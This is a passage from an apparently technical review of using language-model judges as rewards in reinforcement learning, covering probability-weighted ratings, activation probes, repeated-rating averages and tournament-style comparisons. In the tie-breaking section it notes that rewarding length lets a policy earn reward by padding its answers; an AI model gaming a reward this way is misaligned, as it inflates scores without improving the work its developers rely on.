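Most of the improvement comes from pairs that tie when only the most likely rating is used. When GPT-4o gave ratings without an explanation, 17% of the pairs tied this way, and the weighted scores picked the better response in 72% of those. Breaking those ties at random would be right half the time, so a 22-point improvement on 17% of the pairs should add 3.7 points to overall accuracy. The actual gain was 4.0 points. For Llama 8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. When the most likely ratings differed, the two methods were about equally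 accurate, so weighting does little to correct the judge's other mistakes.

Girrbach and colleagues found similar gains on ten sets of preference pairs. They broke ties in the plain ratings at random. They tested two other signals, the judge's probability of answering "yes" and probes on its internal activations.

| Judge | Plain 1–10 rating | Weighted score | Yes-probability | Activation probe |
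|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | failed | failed | 73% |

Weighting helped Phi-4, Llama and Selene by four to six points. In the study's ranking test of responses from 22 models, it also raised their correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ranking, from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama 70B, from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene and from 0.38 to 0.42 for Phi-4. Switching from a five-point scale to a ten-point one had not raised Llama's correlation.

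When Girrbach and colleagues instead correlated individual scores with reference ratings across many prompts, weighting made almost no difference. The average correlation was 0.60 with weighting and 0.61 without it for Llama, and 0.64 with weighting and 0.63 without it for Selene. Whole-number scores already capture the large differences that produce those correlations. As in Landesberg's benchmark, agreement across prompts is weak evidence of how well scores separate responses to the same prompt.

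### Ratings that take two tokens

Weighting made Qwen3 14B a worse judge. Its accuracy on preference pairs fell from 74% to 64%, and its correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ranking fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so responses that GPT-5-Mini ranked higher tended to get lower scores. Girrbach and colleagues attribute these drops to poorly calibrated output probabilities, which don't reflect what the judge has detected.

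A simpler explanation may be how the model splits numbers into tokens. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a rating of 10 is two tokens, 1 and 0. A program that reads only the first token would count a 10 as a 1 and give the best responses the worst scores. Llama models write 10 as one token, and weighting worked well for Llama 70B and for Selene, which is built on it.

Two other results fit this explanation. Qwen3 14B's yes-probabilities, which don't depend on number tokens, were more accurate than its plain ratings. Its weighted scores also agreed best with the reference ratings (0.55) on a benchmark of only rejected responses, where 10s should be rare. Girrbach and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, and confirming it would require the token probabilities.

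Developers can avoid the problem by using a 1–9 scale, as Wang and colleagues did in their main tests, or by replacing the numbers with letters. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used letters for a 20-level scale so they could extract a probability for each level. The scoring program converts each letter back into a number before averaging.

### Yes-probabilities and activation probes

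A developer can ask the judge whether a response is good, instead of asking for a rating, and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This gives a continuous score from a single token and avoids multi-digit numbers. Girrbach and colleagues found that most yes-probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The scores can still rank the responses correctly, but GRPO also depends on the distances between scores. Suppose four responses have yes-probabilities of 0.999, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.2.

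| Yes-probability | Advantage | Advantage from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | +0.63 | +1.20 |
| 0.99 | +0.61 | +0.44 |
| 0.95 | +0.49 | −0.11 |
| 0.2 | −1.73 | −1.53 |

The raw probabilities give the first three responses almost the same advantage. Converting them to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), keeps the order but spreads out the values near 0 and 1. This helps only if the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 reflects quality, since log-odds also magnify errors in that range.

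An activation probe scores responses using the judge's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, instead of its output probabilities. Girrbach and colleagues recorded the activations at the position where the judge was about to give its rating, trained a small classifier on them to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, and used the classifier's output as the score. Probes raised Prometheus 7B's accuracy from 66% to 73%, although that judge couldn't follow the prompts for the other two methods. For Phi-4, whose weighted scores worked, a probe was no more accurate.

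Probes need training data, which removes part of the advantage of prompting an existing model. In the ranking test, probes trained on GPT-4's preferences from the same collection as the test prompts reached correlations of 0.46 for Qwen3 14B and 0.43 for Phi-4. Probes trained to tell strong models' responses from weak models' responses reached 0.37 and 0.33.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, found a similar dependence on training data in mathematics. Three open models solved problems from two datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and then judged their own answers. If a person checked only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, the probe's scores would expose more of the errors than the yes-probability would in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. But when Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one dataset and applied it to the other, the yes-probability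 separated right answers from wrong ones better in five of the six cases. The switch also changed the models' numerical precision and the limit on answer length, so the dataset may not be the only cause. During reinforcement learning the policy's responses keep changing, so a probe fitted to its early responses could lose accuracy in the same way.

### Fewer ties, more wrong orderings

Weighted scores almost never tie, so some pairs that used to tie end up in the wrong order. GPT-4o tied 17% of RewardBench pairs, and weighting put 28% of those in the wrong order or left them tied. Kwok and colleagues give a more extreme example from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The other never obtained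 the original output from the real database, tested against a modified copy, and submitted a query that failed.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the flaw but described the difference as minor. Kwok and colleagues ran the evaluation 100 times with each method.

| Method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher | Score with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rating, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 |
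| Weighted score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Weighted score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 |

Comparing 12 with 77 overstates the benefit. A coin flip would settle about half of the 88 ties correctly, raising the 12 to about 56, which is the fairer figure to compare with 77. The plain ratings also never favoured the failed attempt, while the 20-level weighted scores did so in 23 runs.

In GRPO, a tie between two responses favours neither, but a wrong ordering favours the worse one. Subtracting wrong orderings from right ones gives 12 for the plain ratings and 54 for the 20-level weighted scores. Over many groups, the weighted scores would therefore push the policy more strongly towards the better response, though they would also produce more wrong orderings. Kwok and colleagues chose this single pair as an illustration, so it can't show the typical size of the effect.

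The prompt shows the judge both attempts and asks it to score each, so these aren't pointwise ratings either. Weighting may matter less in that format. When GPT-4o gave scores without an explanation, weighting raised its accuracy on RewardBench by 4.0 points if it saw one response at a time, but by only 0.2 points, from 87.4% to 87.6%, if it scored both in one prompt.

*TrustJudge* treats the problem as a loss of information. Wang, Song and colleagues prove that two different sets of rating probabilities can have the same most likely rating but different averages, as with the two responses at the start of this section. The average can therefore separate responses that tie on the most likely rating, but the proof doesn't show that the better response will get the higher average.

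Their experiments measure how often a judge's scores conflict with its own direct comparisons. With Llama 70B as the judge, the conflict rate was 23.3% for plain ratings on a five-point scale and 14.9% for weighted scores on a 100-point scale. Part of this improvement doesn't require the probabilities to contain useful information. Tied scores count as a conflict whenever the comparison picks a winner, so breaking ties at random would resolve about half of those conflicts.

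G-Eval's undivided scores reached 15.8% in the same test. *TrustJudge* improved on G-Eval by only 0.4 to 1.6 points across four judges, so most of the benefit came from using the probabilities at all.

### Scale length with weighted scores

A longer scale adds less once a developer uses the whole distribution. When Wang and colleagues went from a 1–9 scale to a 1–99 scale, the accuracy of GPT-4o's weighted scores fell from 88.0% to 86.7% on RewardBench and from 83.2% to 82.9% on MT-Bench. Llama 8B's accuracy stayed at 79.3% on RewardBench and fell from 81.5% to 81.3% on MT-Bench. These results come without an explanation, but a nine-point scale already lets the average take any value between 1 and 9, and a longer scale also brings in the judge's preference for round numbers.

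*TrustJudge* found more benefit in combining the two changes. Its ablation appears to test each change separately before the full method applies both.

| Judge | Plain, 5 points | Weighted, 5 points | 100 points alone | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 29.7% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama 70B | 23.3% | 17.1% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 25.5% | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The percentages are conflict rates, so lower is better. Even with weighting, a five-point scale may be too coarse and a nine-point scale fine enough. The two studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with human preferences, while *TrustJudge* compared them with the judge's own choices.

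Kwok and colleagues report that accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose from 73.1% at a granularity of 1 to 77.5% at a granularity of 20. A scale with one level would tie every pair, so a granularity of 1 must mean something else, possibly the number of token probabilities extracted, which the paper describes scaling elsewhere. In that case, the score at a granularity of 1 would be the most likely rating, and the 4.4-point gain would measure the effect of weighting instead of the effect of more levels. The database example is clearer evidence for 20 levels, because using them raised the number of correct orderings from 69 to 77.

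### Explanations before the rating

Many judge prompts ask for an explanation before the rating, which leaves less information in the rating probabilities. After writing that a response has one minor flaw, for example, a judge puts nearly all the probability on one rating. On the 1–9 scale, GPT-4o's probabilities had an average standard deviation of 0.82 points when it gave only a rating and 0.31 points when it explained first. For Llama 8B, the figures were 0.81 and 0.48.

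The probability of a rating depends on every explanation the judge might have written:

p(k) = Σ p(e) · p(k | e)

where e runs over possible explanations. A single run gives only p(k | e) for the explanation that the judge happened to write. Suppose half of its explanations lead to a 7 and half to a 9, each with near certainty. The full average is 8, but the weighted score from any one run is close to 7 or 9. Greedy decoding makes the result repeatable without bringing it closer to 8.

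In tests by Wang and colleagues, leaving out the explanation raised average RewardBench accuracy by 6.5 points for weighted scores and 1.4 points for the most likely ratings. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points, so the smaller judges accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

Other work also supports giving the verdict first, though for different reasons. In checklist-style grading with ordinary verdicts rather than weighted scores, Zhang and colleagues found that a verdict followed by a critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. They suggest that an inaccurate critique can lead a weaker judge to a wrong verdict. A developer who wants an explanation can request it after the rating, when it can't affect the rating's probabilities. But the judge will then explain the number it output, not the uncertainty reflected in the probabilities of the other ratings.

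Good reasoning can still be worth the loss of spread. On Terminal-Bench pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's weighted scores were right 74.7% of the time in a single run. When Kwok and colleagues gave it an analysis written by the stronger GPT-5.5, accuracy rose to 80.1%. The earlier tests used brief explanations from models released in 2024 or before, so their results may not apply to judges that reason at length on difficult tasks.

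### Missing probabilities

Kwok and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't return token probabilities through their public interfaces. They worked around this by having GPT-5.5 analyse both attempts, then having Gemini read the analysis and supply the rating probabilities.

They report that accuracy rose from 74.9% with GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores to 80.1% with Gemini's probabilities, and that the tie rate fell from 10.9% to zero. But they define accuracy as the share of pairs in which the correct attempt scores strictly higher, so ties apparently count as failures. If GPT-5.5's ties were broken at random, its expected accuracy on this test would be 80.4%, slightly higher than with Gemini's probabilities.

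Other interfaces return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. This is enough for a nine-point scale or for 20 letters, but on a 100-point scale the average leaves out every rating outside the top 20. This usually matters little, because judges put most of the probability on a few round numbers. The limit can matter more when the score is the probability of "yes." If a judge is so confident that "no" falls outside the top 20, the calculated probability of "yes" is exactly 1, and several good responses may tie again.

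### What the average leaves out

Averaging also discards information. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both produce a weighted score of 3. The split may reflect uncertainty about whether the response contains a serious error, which could matter for training.

Wang and colleagues tested a risk-averse score that subtracts a penalty for possible low ratings:

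S_risk = S − √(Σ p(k) · max(S − k, 0)²)

The penalty is zero for the certain 3. For the even split, the rating falls 2 points below the average half the time, so the penalty is √(0.5 × 4), or 1.41, and the score drops to 1.59. On RewardBench, the penalized score was slightly more accurate than the ordinary average for both GPT-4o (88.4% vs. 88.0%) and Llama 8B (79.9% vs. 79.3%). In training, the penalty could make a policy avoid unusual answers that are hard for the judge to assess, even when they are good.

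Averaging also assumes equal steps in quality between ratings. If a judge reserves 9 for exceptional work, the difference in quality between an 8 and a 9 may be much larger than between a 7 and an 8. The average can then put responses in the wrong order even when the probabilities are accurate.

### Training with weighted scores

Kwok and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B on MATH, with sixteen answers per problem. One version rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. The other also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, using a score based on weighted ratings that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to pairs of answers. They standardised this score within each group and multiplied it by 0.1 before adding it to the reward. Averaged over three runs, the second version reached the same accuracy as the first in about 10% fewer steps.

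The added score was meant to help when every answer to a problem is wrong. Correctness then gives all sixteen answers the same reward, but the judge's score can still be higher for better reasoning. (In such groups, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the factor of 0.1.) The baseline used no judge, so the gain shows that the judge's feedback helped a little, not that weighted scores work better than plain ones. The judge also compared answers in pairs, and correctness remained the main reward, so the result provides little evidence about tasks where a pointwise rating is the only signal.

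The same paper reports a larger gain in robotics. Qwen 3.6 35B received ten frames from each attempt at a simulated task and rated the robot's progress on a 20-level scale. Adding the weighted ratings to the task reward raised the final success rate from 69% to 76%. The baseline, which again had no judge, needed about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rates. This run used a different algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, which doesn't compare responses within a group.

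*UniWorld-V2* (2025) also uses weighted scores, without a correctness reward, to train image-editing models. The policy produces a group of edited images for each instruction, and a multimodal judge rates each edit from 0 to 5 without writing an explanation first. The training program averages the six possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Like GRPO, the training method, DiffusionNFT, subtracts the group's average reward. Training excludes groups with a high average and little variation, because normalising their rewards would mostly amplify noise.

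On ImgEdit, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 grades on a five-point scale, training raised the score of FLUX.1 Kontext from 3.71 to 4.02 and that of Qwen-Image-Edit from 4.35 to 4.48. Weighted scores can therefore serve as the main reward for a policy. The gains are measured from each model's score before this training, so they also include the effects of the training method and the filter.

*TrustJudge* comes closer to a direct comparison with plain ratings. Wang, Song and colleagues used judge scores to choose preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 questions, then trained two models on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. This method doesn't generate new responses during training. The table shows win rates on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. The length-adjusted rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

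| Model and scores used for training | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before preference training | 11.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 8B, plain 5-point ratings | 19.1% | 20.9% |
| Llama 8B, weighted 100-point scores | 20.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before preference training | 11.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain 5-point ratings | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, weighted 100-point scores | 18.5% | 18.8% |

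Weighted scores did better for both models, but adjusting for length removes about half of the improvement. The remaining gains of 1.4 and 1.7 points are small enough that chance could explain much of them. The experiment also changed both the scale and the weighting, so either could be responsible. Plain five-point ratings had already produced most of the improvement over the starting models, despite their ties. Preference training may be less sensitive to ties than GRPO, because a developer can build each pair from responses with clearly different scores and leave out the rest.

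## Averaging repeated ratings of the same response

When an interface doesn't return token probabilities, a developer can estimate the judge's average rating by requesting several ratings of each response and taking their mean. Four ratings on a 1–10 scale add up to between 4 and 40, so their mean can take 37 values instead of ten. In general, the mean of k ratings can take 9k + 1 values, spaced 1/k of a point apart.

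The extra values appear only if the judge's ratings vary between calls. If a judge gives two responses an 8 every time, both will still average 8 after a hundred calls.

### How noise reveals small differences

In the earlier example of rating probabilities, the judge gives response A a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities of 10%, 55% and 35%, and gives response B the same scores with probabilities of 35%, 55% and 10%. Their long-run averages, 8.25 and 7.75, are only half a point apart. The table shows the results when the judge rates each response k times and the ratings are averaged. The second column is the standard deviation of each response's average.

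| Ratings averaged (k) | Typical error | A higher | Tie | B higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 50.8% | 37.2% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 0.22 | 92.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| 16 | 0.16 | 98.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The error of an average of k ratings shrinks with the square root of k, so halving it takes four times as many ratings. Averaging reduces both ties and wrong orderings, whereas single random ratings break ties partly by chance.

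Averaging may help less when the judge is more consistent. Suppose a judge's scores for two responses centre on 8.0 and 8.3 before it rounds them to whole numbers. If the unrounded scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the averages of the rounded scores settle near 8.0 and 8.3, and after sixteen ratings of each response the better one has the higher average about 90% of the time. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 points, the better response gets a 9 on about 2% of calls, and the two responses still tie 69% of the time after sixteen ratings each.

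Averaging removes only the errors that change between calls. If a judge overrates a response by b points on average and its ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of the mean is

√(b² + σ²/k)

With b = 0.3 and σ = 0.6, averaging sixteen ratings cuts the error from 0.67 to 0.34, but no number of ratings can bring it below 0.3. Using different models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items that all nine models in a panel got wrong. On RewardBench, the panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while its best member, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 95.5% of the time.

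Averaging can also do harm when responses are equally good. In the earlier example of eight such responses, each rated 8 with probability 0.9 and 7 otherwise, all eight scores are the same in 43% of groups with one rating per response, but in only 3% with the average of four. GRPO then scales up the small random differences between the averages into advantages of the usual size.

### Averaging over explanations

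If a judge gives only a rating, a single probability-weighted score makes repeated calls at a temperature of 1 unnecessary. If the judge writes an explanation before rating, that score reflects only that explanation, while repeated calls average over many explanations.

The variance of a single rating therefore has two parts:

Var(rating) = average variance within an explanation + variance between explanations

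Weighting by token probabilities removes the first part, while averaging k calls divides both parts by k. When half of the explanations lead to a 7 and half to a 9, as in the earlier example, the mean of four calls equals the true average of 8 only 37.5% of the time, and 12.5% of the time it is still 7 or 9.

Developers can combine the two methods by averaging several weighted ratings. When Kwok and colleagues averaged sixteen weighted ratings instead of using one, accuracy on Terminal-Bench pairs rose from 74.7% to about 77.5%. On pairs of robot videos, averaging eight raised accuracy from 81.5% to 87.4%.

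### How far ties fall

Kwok and colleagues also averaged ordinary whole-number ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tie rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 26.7% with one rating to 5.5% with sixteen. A single weighted rating never tied and was about as accurate as the sixteen-rating average. (The judge again saw both attempts in one prompt.)

That comparison probably understates how well averaging works, because it apparently counts ties as failures. Randomly breaking the ties that remain in 5.5% of cases would raise the accuracy of averaging sixteen ratings by almost three points, matching that of averaging sixteen weighted ratings.

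The scoring rule matters even more for GPT-5.5's ratings. The last column of the table gives half credit for each tie.

| GPT-5.5 ratings averaged | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher | Score with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 14.2% | 80.4% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 80.9% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 15.4% | 81.1% |
| 8 | 78.4% | 5.8% | 15.8% | 81.3% |
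| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 15.9% | 81.6% |

Averaging sixteen ratings raised strict accuracy by 4.2 points, but raised accuracy with half credit for ties by only 1.2. About 71% of the pairs that stopped tying ended up in the right order. Five percent of pairs still tied after sixteen ratings, possibly because GPT-5.5's ratings of those attempts hardly varied.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging on pointwise ratings. Their judges rated four responses to each of 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, explaining each rating and then giving a whole number from 1 to 10. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, averaging eight ratings per response cut the tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5% and raised the share of prompts on which the best response won from 71.7% to 81.5%.

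Ties count as errors here too. Random tie-breaking could have raised accuracy by as much as 10.2 points for single ratings and 2.3 points for averages, so the improvement beyond breaking ties may be as small as about 2 points. Averaging eight ratings helped cheaper judges more, raising accuracy by 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano, with most of the gain coming from the first three ratings.

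Lail and Markham's temperature test fits the account of noise given above. Single ratings from GPT-5.4 were 71–73% accurate at every temperature. Averaging eight ratings added 9.8 points at a temperature of 1 but only 4.6 at 0, where the judge's outputs still varied a little. Some of the extra gain at 1 may come from noise breaking ties at random, which raises accuracy under this scoring rule.

### Summed votes in DeepSeek-GRM

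Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built repeated rating into a dedicated reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. The model has 27 billion parameters and reads a prompt and all the candidate responses. It writes principles for judging responses to that prompt, then a critique, and then gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

The program runs the model k times, shuffling the responses each time to counter position bias, and adds up each response's scores. The paper calls this voting, although the program doesn't take a majority. A sum of 32 scores can take 289 values. Standard GRPO would compute the same advantages from the sum as from the mean.

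A second model, the meta reward model, can first filter the runs by predicting whether each critique is sound. The program then adds up only the scores from the half that this model rates highest. The table gives overall scores on a set of reward-model benchmarks.

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| One sampled run | 67.9 |
| One run with greedy decoding | 69.9 |
| Sum of 8 runs | 70.6 |
| Sum of 32 runs | 71.0 |
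| Best run of 32, chosen by the meta reward model | 71.5 |
| Sum of the best 16 runs of 32 | 72.8 |

These tests broke ties at random, so the gains don't come from penalising ties. Summing 32 runs scored 3.1 points higher than one sampled run, but only 1.1 points higher than one greedy run, which takes far less compute. Picking a single good run also beat summing all 32, so filtering out bad critiques mattered at least as much as a wider range of rewards.

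In the same tests, CLoud, a reward model that writes a critique and then outputs a decimal score, gained only 0.3 points from eight runs. The gain was small because its scores hardly changed between runs, even though its critiques changed considerably.

The paper leaves the use of DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, so these results don't show whether training on summed votes produces a better policy.

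Later reward models have outperformed DeepSeek-GRM without summing points. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges that read two responses and name the better one. The 70-billion-parameter judge scored 69.6 on PPE, one of the benchmarks above, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2 with one run and 65.2 with 32 filtered runs. But that judge started from a much larger model, and the 8-billion-parameter judge scored only 59.8. Combining 32 verdicts raised the larger judge's score by only 0.8 points. The reward models in *EnGRICH* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), both from late 2026, also choose between two responses.

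### The cost of a training step

A training step with 64 prompts and eight responses to each needs 512 × k ratings.

| Ratings per response (k) | Ratings per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 512 |
| 4 | 2,048 |
| 8 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 8,192 |
| 32 | 16,384 |

If every rating takes a separate call, rating each response seven times requires 3,584 calls, as many as comparing every pair within each group in both orders.

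The cost of rating a response usually grows more slowly than the number of ratings, because many interfaces can return several replies to one request and charge only once for the prompt and the response being rated. Eight ratings from GPT-5.4 cost Lail and Markham five times as much as one. At the same prices, three would cost about 2.1 times as much as one.

Extra ratings take the least compute when the judge gives no explanation. In the training runs by Patel and colleagues, the judge's reply was a JSON object of fewer than 20 tokens, so most of the compute went to reading the response. But in that case, one set of token probabilities would give the average that many repeated ratings would approach. Repeated ratings are most useful when the judge reasons at length, although each one then requires generating another full explanation.

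A smaller judge can offset this. The average of eight GPT-5.4 mini ratings was right on 79.2% of prompts, compared with 71.7% for a single GPT-5.4 rating, and cost 1.2 times as much. Lail and Markham also tried using the spread of the smaller model's ratings to decide how many ratings to request from the larger one, but this method was right on only 74.9% of prompts at 1.6 times the cost.

### Why majority voting keeps the ties

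A developer can also combine repeated ratings by majority voting, which keeps the most common rating. This reduces noise but always returns a whole number. The most common rating for both responses A and B in the first table is 8, so as the number of ratings grows, majority voting gives them the same score nearly every time. Single ratings tied them only 37% of the time.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of turning a judge's rating probabilities into one score. When the judge gives many ratings without explanations, the majority vote approaches the most likely rating and the average approaches the probability-weighted score. The table gives their RewardBench results for ratings on a 1–9 scale.

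| Score used | GPT-4o ties | GPT-4o accuracy | Llama 8B ties | Llama 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating | 17% | 84.0% | 35% | 72.2% |
| Median rating | 17% | 84.6% | 29% | 73.6% |
| Average, rounded to a whole number | 16% | 85.2% | 26% | 75.0% |
| Average, not rounded | almost none | 88.0% | almost none | 79.3% |

Rounding the average removed most of its advantage over the most likely rating, so a program that averages repeated ratings should pass the unrounded average to training.

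Voting protects against stray ratings. Seven 8s and a 1 have a mean of 7.1, but the most common rating is still 8. This helps if the 1 was a mistake, but if it reflects a real error that the judge usually misses, voting discards the only evidence of that error.

*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median of three different judges' scores for a similar reason. When two judges give a 1 and the third gives a 0, the mean is a value that none of them chose. This is a reasonable objection to averaging when the score serves as a verdict, but in GRPO the intermediate values separate the responses.

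Patel and colleagues tested majority voting in training with MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward. They rewarded each response with the most common of 1, 8, 16 or 32 ratings. The trained policy's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model rose from 53.2% with one rating to 54.6% with 16, and was slightly lower with 32. The reward reached during training levelled off after eight ratings. They didn't test averaging the same 16 ratings, which would have required no extra judge calls and could have separated responses that shared a most common rating.

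## Breaking ties by comparing responses

Software can break a tie without calling the judge again. The simplest rule is a random draw. Suppose the training program adds a small random number u to each tied reward, drawn without regard to the response and zero on average. If d is the change in the policy's parameters that would make the response more likely, the expected effect of the draw is

E[u · d] = E[u] · E[d] = 0

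So the draw adds variance to the update but no expected signal.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make this noise large. If the program converts the opening case's ratings (one 9, six 8s and one 7) into ranks and orders the 8s at random, the six tied responses get advantages of ±0.22, ±0.65 and ±1.09 in random order. Each still has an expected advantage of zero, but noise makes up 42% of the sum of the group's squared advantages. Because that sum is always 8, the advantages of the 9 and the 7 shrink from ±2 to ±1.53. In a group whose ratings are all equal, random ranks would replace an update of zero with a full-sized random one.

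A rule based on a visible feature, such as length, can break ties slightly better than chance. Landesberg fitted a formula that predicted reference scores from a judge's score and the response's length, then used the predictions to select responses. Averaged over five judges, this achieved 2.6 percentage points more of the possible improvement than selecting by raw scores. The same kind of formula without length achieved 0.3 points less than raw scores. However, when the judge gave two responses different scores, including length made their predicted order agree with the reference 3.7 points less often.

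Landesberg concludes that length broke ties in ways unrelated to quality. The fall in agreement is weak evidence for this, because the measure leaves out ties, so breaking them adds harder pairs to the count. The five judges tied about 52% of pairs and ordered 71% of the rest correctly. If length had settled every tie and changed nothing else, agreement would have fallen by 3.7 points even if 64% of the ties had been settled correctly. The formula also adjusted scores that weren't tied, so the test doesn't measure exactly how well length breaks ties.

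Length is still a bad tie-breaker for training. A weak link between length and quality can help a little in selection, where the responses already exist, but in training the policy controls the length. If longer responses win ties, the longest response in a uniform group of eight gets an advantage of +1.53 and the shortest gets −1.53, whatever they contain. Every such group pushes the policy toward longer responses, so the effect accumulates. The policy can then earn reward by padding its answers, which makes length useless as a sign of quality.

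### Turning comparisons into rewards

A direct comparison adds information about quality. In Landesberg's test, it was right on 78.5% of the tied pairs whose reference scores differed. To use comparisons in GRPO, a developer has to combine them into one reward per response.

The most thorough method compares every pair in the group and rewards each response with its win rate, the share of its comparisons it wins. Zhang and colleagues report that Pref-GRPO, a 2025 method for training text-to-image models, works this way. Their own method, ArenaRL, published in January 2026, is designed to need fewer comparisons. Its judge scores two responses side by side, then scores them again in reverse order, and the response with the higher total score wins.

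One of the less compute-intensive schemes they tested uses an anchor response. The policy generates the anchor with greedy decoding and samples seven other responses at a higher temperature. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor, and the program ranks all eight by the scores they received. This takes only seven comparisons, but the judge never compares the sampled responses with each other, so small differences between them are easy to miss.

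Seeded elimination adds a knockout tournament. The anchor comparisons determine the seeding, and the top seed meets the bottom seed in the first round so that the best responses don't eliminate each other early. A response's rank depends on how far it gets, and average scores from earlier matches break ties between responses that lose in the same round.

*Tournament-GRPO* uses random draws instead of seeding and repeats the tournament several times. A response earns one point for each match it wins. In a knockout of eight responses, the winner gets three points, the runner-up two, the two losing semi-finalists one each and the four first-round losers none. A single tournament leaves 7 of the 28 pairs of responses tied, and repeating it with new draws breaks many of those ties. Another version puts four responses in each match and lets two advance.

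Comparing responses takes the least compute when the judge scores the whole group in one prompt. In OpenPipe's *RULER*, the judge reads all the responses and gives each a score from 0 to 1, which GRPO uses directly as the reward.

| Method | Judge calls for eight responses |
|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 8 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 |
| Anchor, both orders | 14 |
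| Seeded elimination, both orders | 28 |
| Random knockout, one order, repeated M times | 7M |
| Matches of four, repeated M times | 3M |
| Whole group in one prompt | 1 |

ArenaRL converts ranks into evenly spaced rewards:

r_i = 1 − rank_i / (N − 1)

Here N is the group size, and the best response has rank 0. For eight responses, the rewards run from 1 down to 0 in steps of 1/7, and the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. Score compression can't affect these numbers. But ranks discard the size of each difference, so the last-ranked response gets −1.53 whether it fails completely or is only slightly worse than the rest.

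RULER's scores keep some of that information. The distances between scores affect the advantages in GRPO, although OpenPipe says that only relative rankings matter. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, while 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give +0.84, +0.56 and −1.40. The judge can still give two responses the same score.

OpenPipe reports that RULER slightly outperformed hand-written rewards on three of four tasks, but this doesn't show how it compares with separate ratings. Yu's test with lunar-lander descriptions gives more direct evidence for judging a group together. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied 50% of pairs when it scored each description separately, but only 2.7% when it ranked about seven at a time. Its rankings were about as accurate as its direct comparisons of two descriptions (65.7% and 66.0%) and took far fewer calls. However, language-model responses can be far longer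 than these descriptions, and OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight because larger ones can confuse the judge.

### Results from tournament training

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy using five ways of ranking groups of eight responses. The table shows how often the resulting travel plans beat reference plans from strong proprietary models, excluding ties.

| Ranking method | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
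|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0 | 16.4% |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The Swiss system pairs responses with the same record in each round. Double elimination removes a response after two losses. Seeded elimination performed nearly as well as comparing all pairs, with half the comparisons, and did better on two of the five kinds of travel task. With only 250 test queries, the 0.4-point gap between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

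With groups of sixteen, seeded elimination reached 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with pointwise scores. However, only the tournament judge's input included the agent's reasoning and tool use.

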